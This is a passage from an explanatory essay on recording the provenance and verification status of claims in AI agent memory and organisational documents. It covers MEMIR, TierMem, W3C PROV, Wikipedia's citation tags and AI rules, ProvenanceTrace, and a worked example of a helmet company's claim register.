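Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) redesigned the memory itself in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. Their system, MEMIR, stores evidence, cues and claims separately. Evidence is the exact wording of a conversation. Cues, such as names and dates, help the system find information. Claims are statements that a model derives from the evidence, and each must link to the passage that supports it. Only claims can serve as facts in an answer, so the system can't treat a passage as fact merely because it mentions the right subject.

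MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100 on 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the best of five other systems. Its lead was larger when the right response was to decline to answer (37.5 against 25.0) and when statements in the conversation contradicted each other (32.3 against 20.6). These scores are still low. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and Hu had found that model unreliable at a different rating task. On another test, MEMIR did worse than some other systems at questions that required combining several facts.

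Neither test measured whether "unverified" marks survive. MEMIR could still store "one resident in three holds a card" as a claim, with a correct link to the director's words but no note that she was estimating. An agent that followed the link would at least find that out.

### Tiered memory

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask. The agent might shorten "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", and then nobody can use the note to decide whether a snack is safe. The paper's system, TierMem, keeps short summaries that link to unchangeable pages of the original conversation. A small model first judges whether the summaries are enough to answer a question. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and searches further if necessary.

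The team compared three ways of answering 1,540 questions about long conversations:

| What the system reads | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 seconds |
| Summaries, then originals if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 seconds |
| Originals every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues report a 54% saving in input tokens over reading the originals every time. The saving falls to about 46% when the 584 tokens the system uses to decide whether to check the originals are included. When the system opened the originals, it answered 81.7% of questions correctly with links and 77.5% when it had to search for the right page.

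The system is weakest at deciding whether to look back. Answering from the summaries alone produced wrong answers to 378 questions. The system still relied on the summaries for 106 of these, and in 96 of those cases the summaries did not contain the answer.

A missing "unverified" mark would probably be harder to notice than the missing details in these tests. If someone asks which book a friend recommended, a summary that mentions only "a fantasy series" obviously lacks the title. But "1 in 3" looks like a complete answer to the question of what share of residents hold library cards, so nothing prompts the system to open the page with the director's caveat. Tiered memory would therefore need to include the status in the summary as well, or require agents to open the original before acting on a claim.

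Two other papers support keeping the originals. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to keep, delete or condense their records kept the originals by default, and did better than agents that had to condense them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly correcting the working memory against an unchangeable log. If each rewriting adds at most a fixed amount of error, and each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, the error depends on the time between corrections, not on the age of the memory. This result is theoretical and assumes that the correction works.

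Few systems record enough to do this. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls provenance for agents' memory underdeveloped. It recommends recording each memory entry's source, when it was written, how it was later changed and used, and any conflict with newer evidence. A record of any checks on the entry would also be useful.

Even with a perfect memory of the library's request, an agent could trace the card figure only to the director's estimate. Kwon found that models decided correctly when they could compare a doubtful memory with a second, reliable source. For the card figure, that source is the membership list, which the form-filling agent would need permission to read.

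## Claim-by-claim records for organisations

An "unverified" mark is safer if it doesn't depend on anyone repeating it. An organisation can keep a register with a numbered entry for each claim in its documents, showing whether the claim has been verified. A summary may still omit the mark, but anyone who has the claim's number can look up its status.

Each entry covers one atomic claim, a statement small enough to check on its own. Suppose a company that makes bicycle helmets has an AI system draft its market report. One sentence reads, "Shoppers spent €48 million on children's helmets in 2025, 12% more than in 2024." It makes two claims, and one could be right while the other is wrong. The company enters them separately and words each so that it makes sense alone:

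| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Shoppers spent €48 million on children's helmets in 2025 | Spending on children's helmets rose by 12% from 2024 to 2025 |
| Evidence | None attached | None attached |
| Status | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Checker | None | None |
| Date of entry | 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 |
| Owner | Lena Holt, the report's editor | Lena Holt |

The owner didn't write the sentence, but she answers questions about it and keeps its entry up to date.

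### PROV, a vocabulary for origins

These entries don't show how the sentence came about. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a common vocabulary for recording this. According to Dublin Core, W3C published PROV on 30 April 2013 as twelve documents, four of them formal recommendations.

PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with an origin, such as a dataset, a chart or a sentence. An activity, such as drafting or correcting, uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. A PROV record links them, for example by stating that someone derived a chart from a dataset.

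*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) illustrates the links with the example of Betty, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The record shows that Derek, an analyst, grouped a government dataset by region and drew the chart. Betty finds nothing wrong with his steps, so she opens the dataset and sees that it lacks one postal district. The government agency issues a revised dataset, and Derek draws a new chart from it. The agency can work out from the times in the record that the faulty chart was the latest version for about a month.

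W3C's *PROV DM*, which defines the PROV vocabulary, has standard terms for revisions, quotations and primary sources, but none for a check, such as a second person comparing a claim with its source. An organisation can record each check as an activity and its result as an entity. PROV also lets people record who wrote a provenance record and when, which is useful because the record itself could be wrong.

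### Wikipedia's tags and its rules on AI

Wikipedia's volunteers have marked the status of individual claims since 2006. An editor can put "citation needed" directly after a statement that has no source. Wikipedia's page on "citation needed" describes the tag as a request for another editor to supply one. The tag can include a reason and a date. Capipedia's *Template:Citation needed/doc* explains that the date puts the article in a monthly category, so editors can find the oldest requests. A separate tag covers claims that newer publications no longer support.

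Readers see the tag where they need it, but a sentence without one isn't necessarily sound. Editors remove the tag when they add a citation, whether or not a second person has compared the citation with the claim. Wikipedia's *Citation needed templates do not excuse citations* also describes people who abuse the tag by attaching it to their own new claims, as if it gave them permission to leave out the source. Company staff could treat "unchecked" the same way. Wikipedia's remedy is a loose deadline, after which editors may usually delete a claim that is still unsourced. Capipedia's *Template:Better source needed/doc* tells editors to remove contentious, poorly sourced claims about living people immediately instead of tagging them.

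English Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule on AI on 20 March 2026. It prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous rule covered only articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to translate and to do basic copyediting of their own writing. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that a model asked for a copyedit may "change the meaning of the text", so that the cited sources no longer support it. The mismatch is easy to miss because the citation stays in place. A company's register should therefore reset a claim to "unchecked" whenever its wording changes.

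Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation allows editors to keep a raw AI translation in a draft area if they immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. This tag is more useful than "unchecked" because it specifies who is qualified to do the check. Editors should also mention AI use in the edit summary, which is saved in the page's history, according to Wikipedia's page on large language models. Readers therefore see a claim's status beside the sentence but have to look in the history for its origin.

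Volunteers who clean up AI text on Wikipedia can't rely on its style, because some people write like language models. A high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason for speedy deletion either, according to the Taiwanese news report 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. The volunteers therefore also open the cited sources. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, they found an AI-written passage that cited real German and French documents. Both were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Because the passage had citations, nobody would have tagged it "citation needed". One volunteer has built a tool to flag such mismatches, but Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the cleanup project, says it also makes mistakes.

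### From an AI draft to a board paper

At the helmet company, Lena asks the AI system where it found the €48 million. It gives her an article in a trade magazine, which cites an annual survey by a retailers' association. On page 12 of the survey, she finds that €48 million is the spending on children's helmets and knee pads together. Helmets alone came to €38 million. The previous survey gives €34 million for 2024, so the 12% growth was right. The entry for claim 1 now has this history:

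| Date | Amount | Evidence | Status | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | €48 million | None attached | Unchecked | None |
| 4 March, morning | €48 million | Survey, page 12 | Contradicted, includes knee pads | Lena Holt |
| 4 March, afternoon | €38 million | Survey, page 12 | Unchecked, new wording | None |
| 5 March | €38 million | Survey, page 12 | Supported | Omar Reyes |

Omar does the last check because Lena wrote the correction. The evidence column names only the survey, since the magazine took its figure from there and adds no independent support. In a slightly simplified version of PROV's notation, the origin of the claim looks like this:

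```
wasGeneratedBy(claim1-v1, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, ai-system)
wasDerivedFrom(claim1-v2, claim1-v1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasDerivedFrom(claim1-v2, survey, [prov:type='prov:PrimarySource'])
```

The first two lines record that the AI system drafted version 1. The others record that version 2 revises version 1 and that the new amount comes from the survey.

In September a finance manager writes a board paper about building a second factory. The accounts show that the company sold €3.8 million of children's helmets in 2025, all through its own shops. He divides this by the €38 million market size in claim 1 and writes, "We have 10% of the market." The AI system's original figure for the market size would have given 8%. He records the sales figure as claim 3 and the market share as claim 4, and links claim 4 to claims 1 and 3. Omar has already checked both inputs, so after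 checking the division he can mark claim 4 as supported. If either input were unchecked, claim 4 would be unchecked too, as in Lean.

### Withdrawn sources and expired checks

On 2 November the association withdraws its survey because a large chain counted some of its 2025 sales twice. Lena records the withdrawal once, and the register's software follows the links to every claim that relied on the survey. A week later the association publishes a corrected edition:

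| Claim | Relies on | Status on 2 November | Value in the corrected edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending in 2025 was €38 million | 2025 survey | Source withdrawn | €36 million |
| 2. Spending rose by 12% | 2024 and 2025 surveys | Source withdrawn | 6% |
| 3. The company sold €3.8 million | Company accounts | Supported | €3.8 million |
| 4. The company has 10% of the market | Claims 1 and 3 | Depends on a withdrawn source | 11% |

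The board can probably ignore the change in market share, but it could change its mind about the factory if growth is 6% instead of 12%. Software can find the claims that need another look, but a person has to decide which matter. Someone also has to write to the board, because its members may have saved or printed the September paper. The old entries stay in the register, as in a laboratory's audit trail, so that anyone can see why the paper gave 10%.

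PROV's term for the withdrawal is invalidation, which W3C defines as the start of an entity's "destruction, cessation, or expiry". Invalidating the survey doesn't automatically invalidate claims derived from it, so the company needs its own rule for those claims. If the rule flags every document that mentions the survey, staff will get many useless alerts. US intelligence analysts list background reading separately from evidence, and doing the same here would limit the alerts to claims that depend on the survey.

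A check can also lapse without anyone finding a mistake. "We have 10% of the market" is in the present tense, so it becomes less reliable as competitors launch new helmets. Omar could give his check an expiry date of 31 March 2027, when the next survey is due. After that, the status would change to "check expired", meaning only that somebody should look again. In a similar example from W3C, a voucher for two-for-one beer still exists after happy hour but is no longer valid. The finance manager could avoid the problem by writing "We had 10% of the market in 2025", which new competitors can't make false.

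### ProvenanceTrace

Software can do part of this work. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a prototype from the AI company Domyn that splits AI-written answers into atomic claims and looks for evidence for each one.

The prototype has three layers. The first stores the material behind an answer, such as documents, tool output and the logs of AI agents. The second searches this material for names and keywords from the question and the answer, then ranks the passages it finds. In the third, a language model splits the answer into claims and compares each with the sentence it came from. The software then looks for support in the highest-ranked passages. It checks figures more strictly, requiring the value, unit and scale to match. If a claim seems unsupported, the software analyses it again with a specialised language model.

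Saxena and colleagues tested it in two settings:

| | Investment questions | General knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 420 prompts, twice each | 241 prompts, three times each |
| Evidence | Data and logs from eight AI agents | Wikipedia |
| Claims evaluated | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting source among the first five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims marked as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
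| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

They call the remaining claims hallucinations, but "no evidence found" would probably be a more accurate status for the general knowledge questions. The search found no supporting source among its first five results about 27% of the time, so many of the 30% of claims without support may be true, with evidence that the search missed.

The investment results may overstate how well supported the claims were. The evidence included the agents' own logs, so a claim could count as supported because another agent had written the same thing earlier. If one agent had misread the helmet survey and logged €48 million, the final answer would have matched the log, and the error could have counted as supported, with a link to the log as its source.

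Domyn's own language model judged whether the evidence supported the claims, and no people checked its judgements, so the 87.4% shouldn't be read as a measure of accuracy. Saxena and colleagues didn't compare the prototype with other systems or measure how well it splits sentences. They fairly present the results as early evidence that the design is workable.

### Sources an answer cites and sources that influenced it

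Even accurate citations may leave out some of the documents that shaped an answer. An AI system might read ten documents, cite two, and take its wording or a figure from one it didn't cite. If the author later withdraws that uncited document, the register won't flag the answer, because nothing links the answer to the document.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, try to measure the difference. Their system removes one document at a time, has the model answer again, and compares the new answer with the original. The influence score for each document is:

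0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations)

Both changes run from 0, for no difference, to 1, for nothing in common. The system then gives each document one of four labels:

| | High influence score | Low influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

The test questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. On 7,405 questions, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave the expected answer 53.5% of the time. Its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the documents the benchmark lists as evidence, so it often found the right sources but still gave an answer marked wrong. The citation score compares only titles and doesn't measure whether the cited passage supports the answer.

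Faizan and Alharthi didn't measure influence across the whole test, because doing so takes about eleven runs per question. They report one example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited only the two correct documents. But according to the influence scores, one of those was a "hallucinated citation" and seven uncited documents were influential.

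This is weak evidence that the model ignored one of its citations. The average influence score in the example was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65, so removing any of them changed the output a great deal. The cutoff for "high influence" is normally the median score for that question, so a cited document can fall below it and still have a large effect. The score also counts a reworded answer as a change, even if it makes the same point. It can miss real influence too, because removing a document might lower the model's probability for a word from 90% to 60% without changing which word it chooses.

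The distinction is useful even though the measurement is crude. A company can have its AI system log every document it retrieves for an answer, including those it doesn't cite. If the author of an uncited document withdraws it, the claim's owner can review the answer and, if the claim is important, rerun the question without that document.

### Provenance tracing for everyone

*Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes extending such records to society as a whole. A reader could point at any claim in a news article, research paper or AI answer and see its sources, the assumptions behind it, and a reliability score for each link. Software would break documents into atomic claims, follow their citations, and guess at connections that authors hadn't stated. It would also look for circular citations, and so might have caught the one between newspapers and Wikipedia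 in the "Wilhelm" case. An AI answer without sources would get little trust, so developers would have a reason to make their systems' answers easier to trace.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but worries that errors could accumulate when models build on each other's judgements, much as "unverified" marks get lost along a chain of summaries. It also notes that very broad coverage would be expensive. For a related tool that flags misleading rhetoric, Forethought estimates that annotating an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, perhaps hundreds of dollars. Annotation at that price makes more sense for a document with thousands of readers than for one person's browsing.

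The scheme is also most useful once it covers a lot, so its builders would get little feedback early on. Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a tool that splits and tags claims. It also concedes that people may not care enough to use the full system.

A reader, mako yass, pressed the last point in the comments on *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026), arguing that few people ever install browser extensions, so the tool could exist without reaching readers. He then found, to his surprise, that about 30% of internet users have an ad blocker, but noted that ad blockers appeal to almost everyone. Another commenter suggested building the tools into AI assistants instead, but mako yass doubted that a system run mainly by an AI could withstand constant hostile input from the web.

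The objection is much weaker inside a company, where a manager can require a claim number for every figure in a board paper. People will then use the register, though they may not fill it in carefully.

### Where to cut a claim, and who may clear it

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove the part that most needs checking. "Helmet sales rose because the government made helmets compulsory" contains two easy claims, that sales rose and that a law changed. Both can be true even if the law had nothing to do with the sales, so the register needs a third claim, that the law caused the rise. Qualifications such as "the association estimates" have to stay with their claims and shouldn't become separate entries. A good test is whether a checker who sees only the entry would look for the same evidence as someone who had read the whole sentence.

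It makes sense to let anyone lower a claim's status but to restrict who can raise it. A wrong warning wastes a few minutes, while a claim wrongly marked "supported" can end up in a board paper. An AI system can suggest evidence, but if it can also approve the claims it wrote, the status means little. Wikipedia lets the same editor add a citation and remove the "citation needed" tag. This is faster, and Wikipedia can rely on many other readers to notice mistakes. A board paper might have ten readers, so a second person should approve its important figures. But if only one specialist may do so, claims will be held up waiting for approval.

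### Time and false confidence

The investment answers in the ProvenanceTrace test contained about 27 claims each. At five minutes per claim, a person would need more than two hours to check one answer. Checking only the three or four claims without support would take less than 20 minutes, but would miss the claims that the software had wrongly passed. Checking can also fall far behind marking, as on the English Wikipedia, which had about 350,000 "citation needed" notices by early 2016.

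A company can save time by first checking the claims that other claims or decisions depend on. Claim 1 was worth checking because the case for a factory came to depend on it. The software can use the links to count how many entries depend on each claim. A sentence about helmet colours can stay "unchecked" indefinitely, as long as nobody uses it to decide which colours to make.

"Supported", like "review" in a laboratory's records, doesn't show how thorough a check was, so Omar should note which pages he read. Faizan and Alharthi warn that people may rely too much on a system with detailed audit records because they take the records as proof that its answers are correct. A mandatory field makes this worse, since someone in a hurry can fill it in without opening the source. "Unchecked" should therefore always be an acceptable entry, and staff shouldn't get credit for the number of claims they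 clear.

The company can estimate how often its checks are wrong by having a second person repeat a random sample of them without seeing the first results. If 3 of 30 "supported" claims fail the second check, about a tenth of the others may be wrong too, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The company can then print the estimate at the top of the register.
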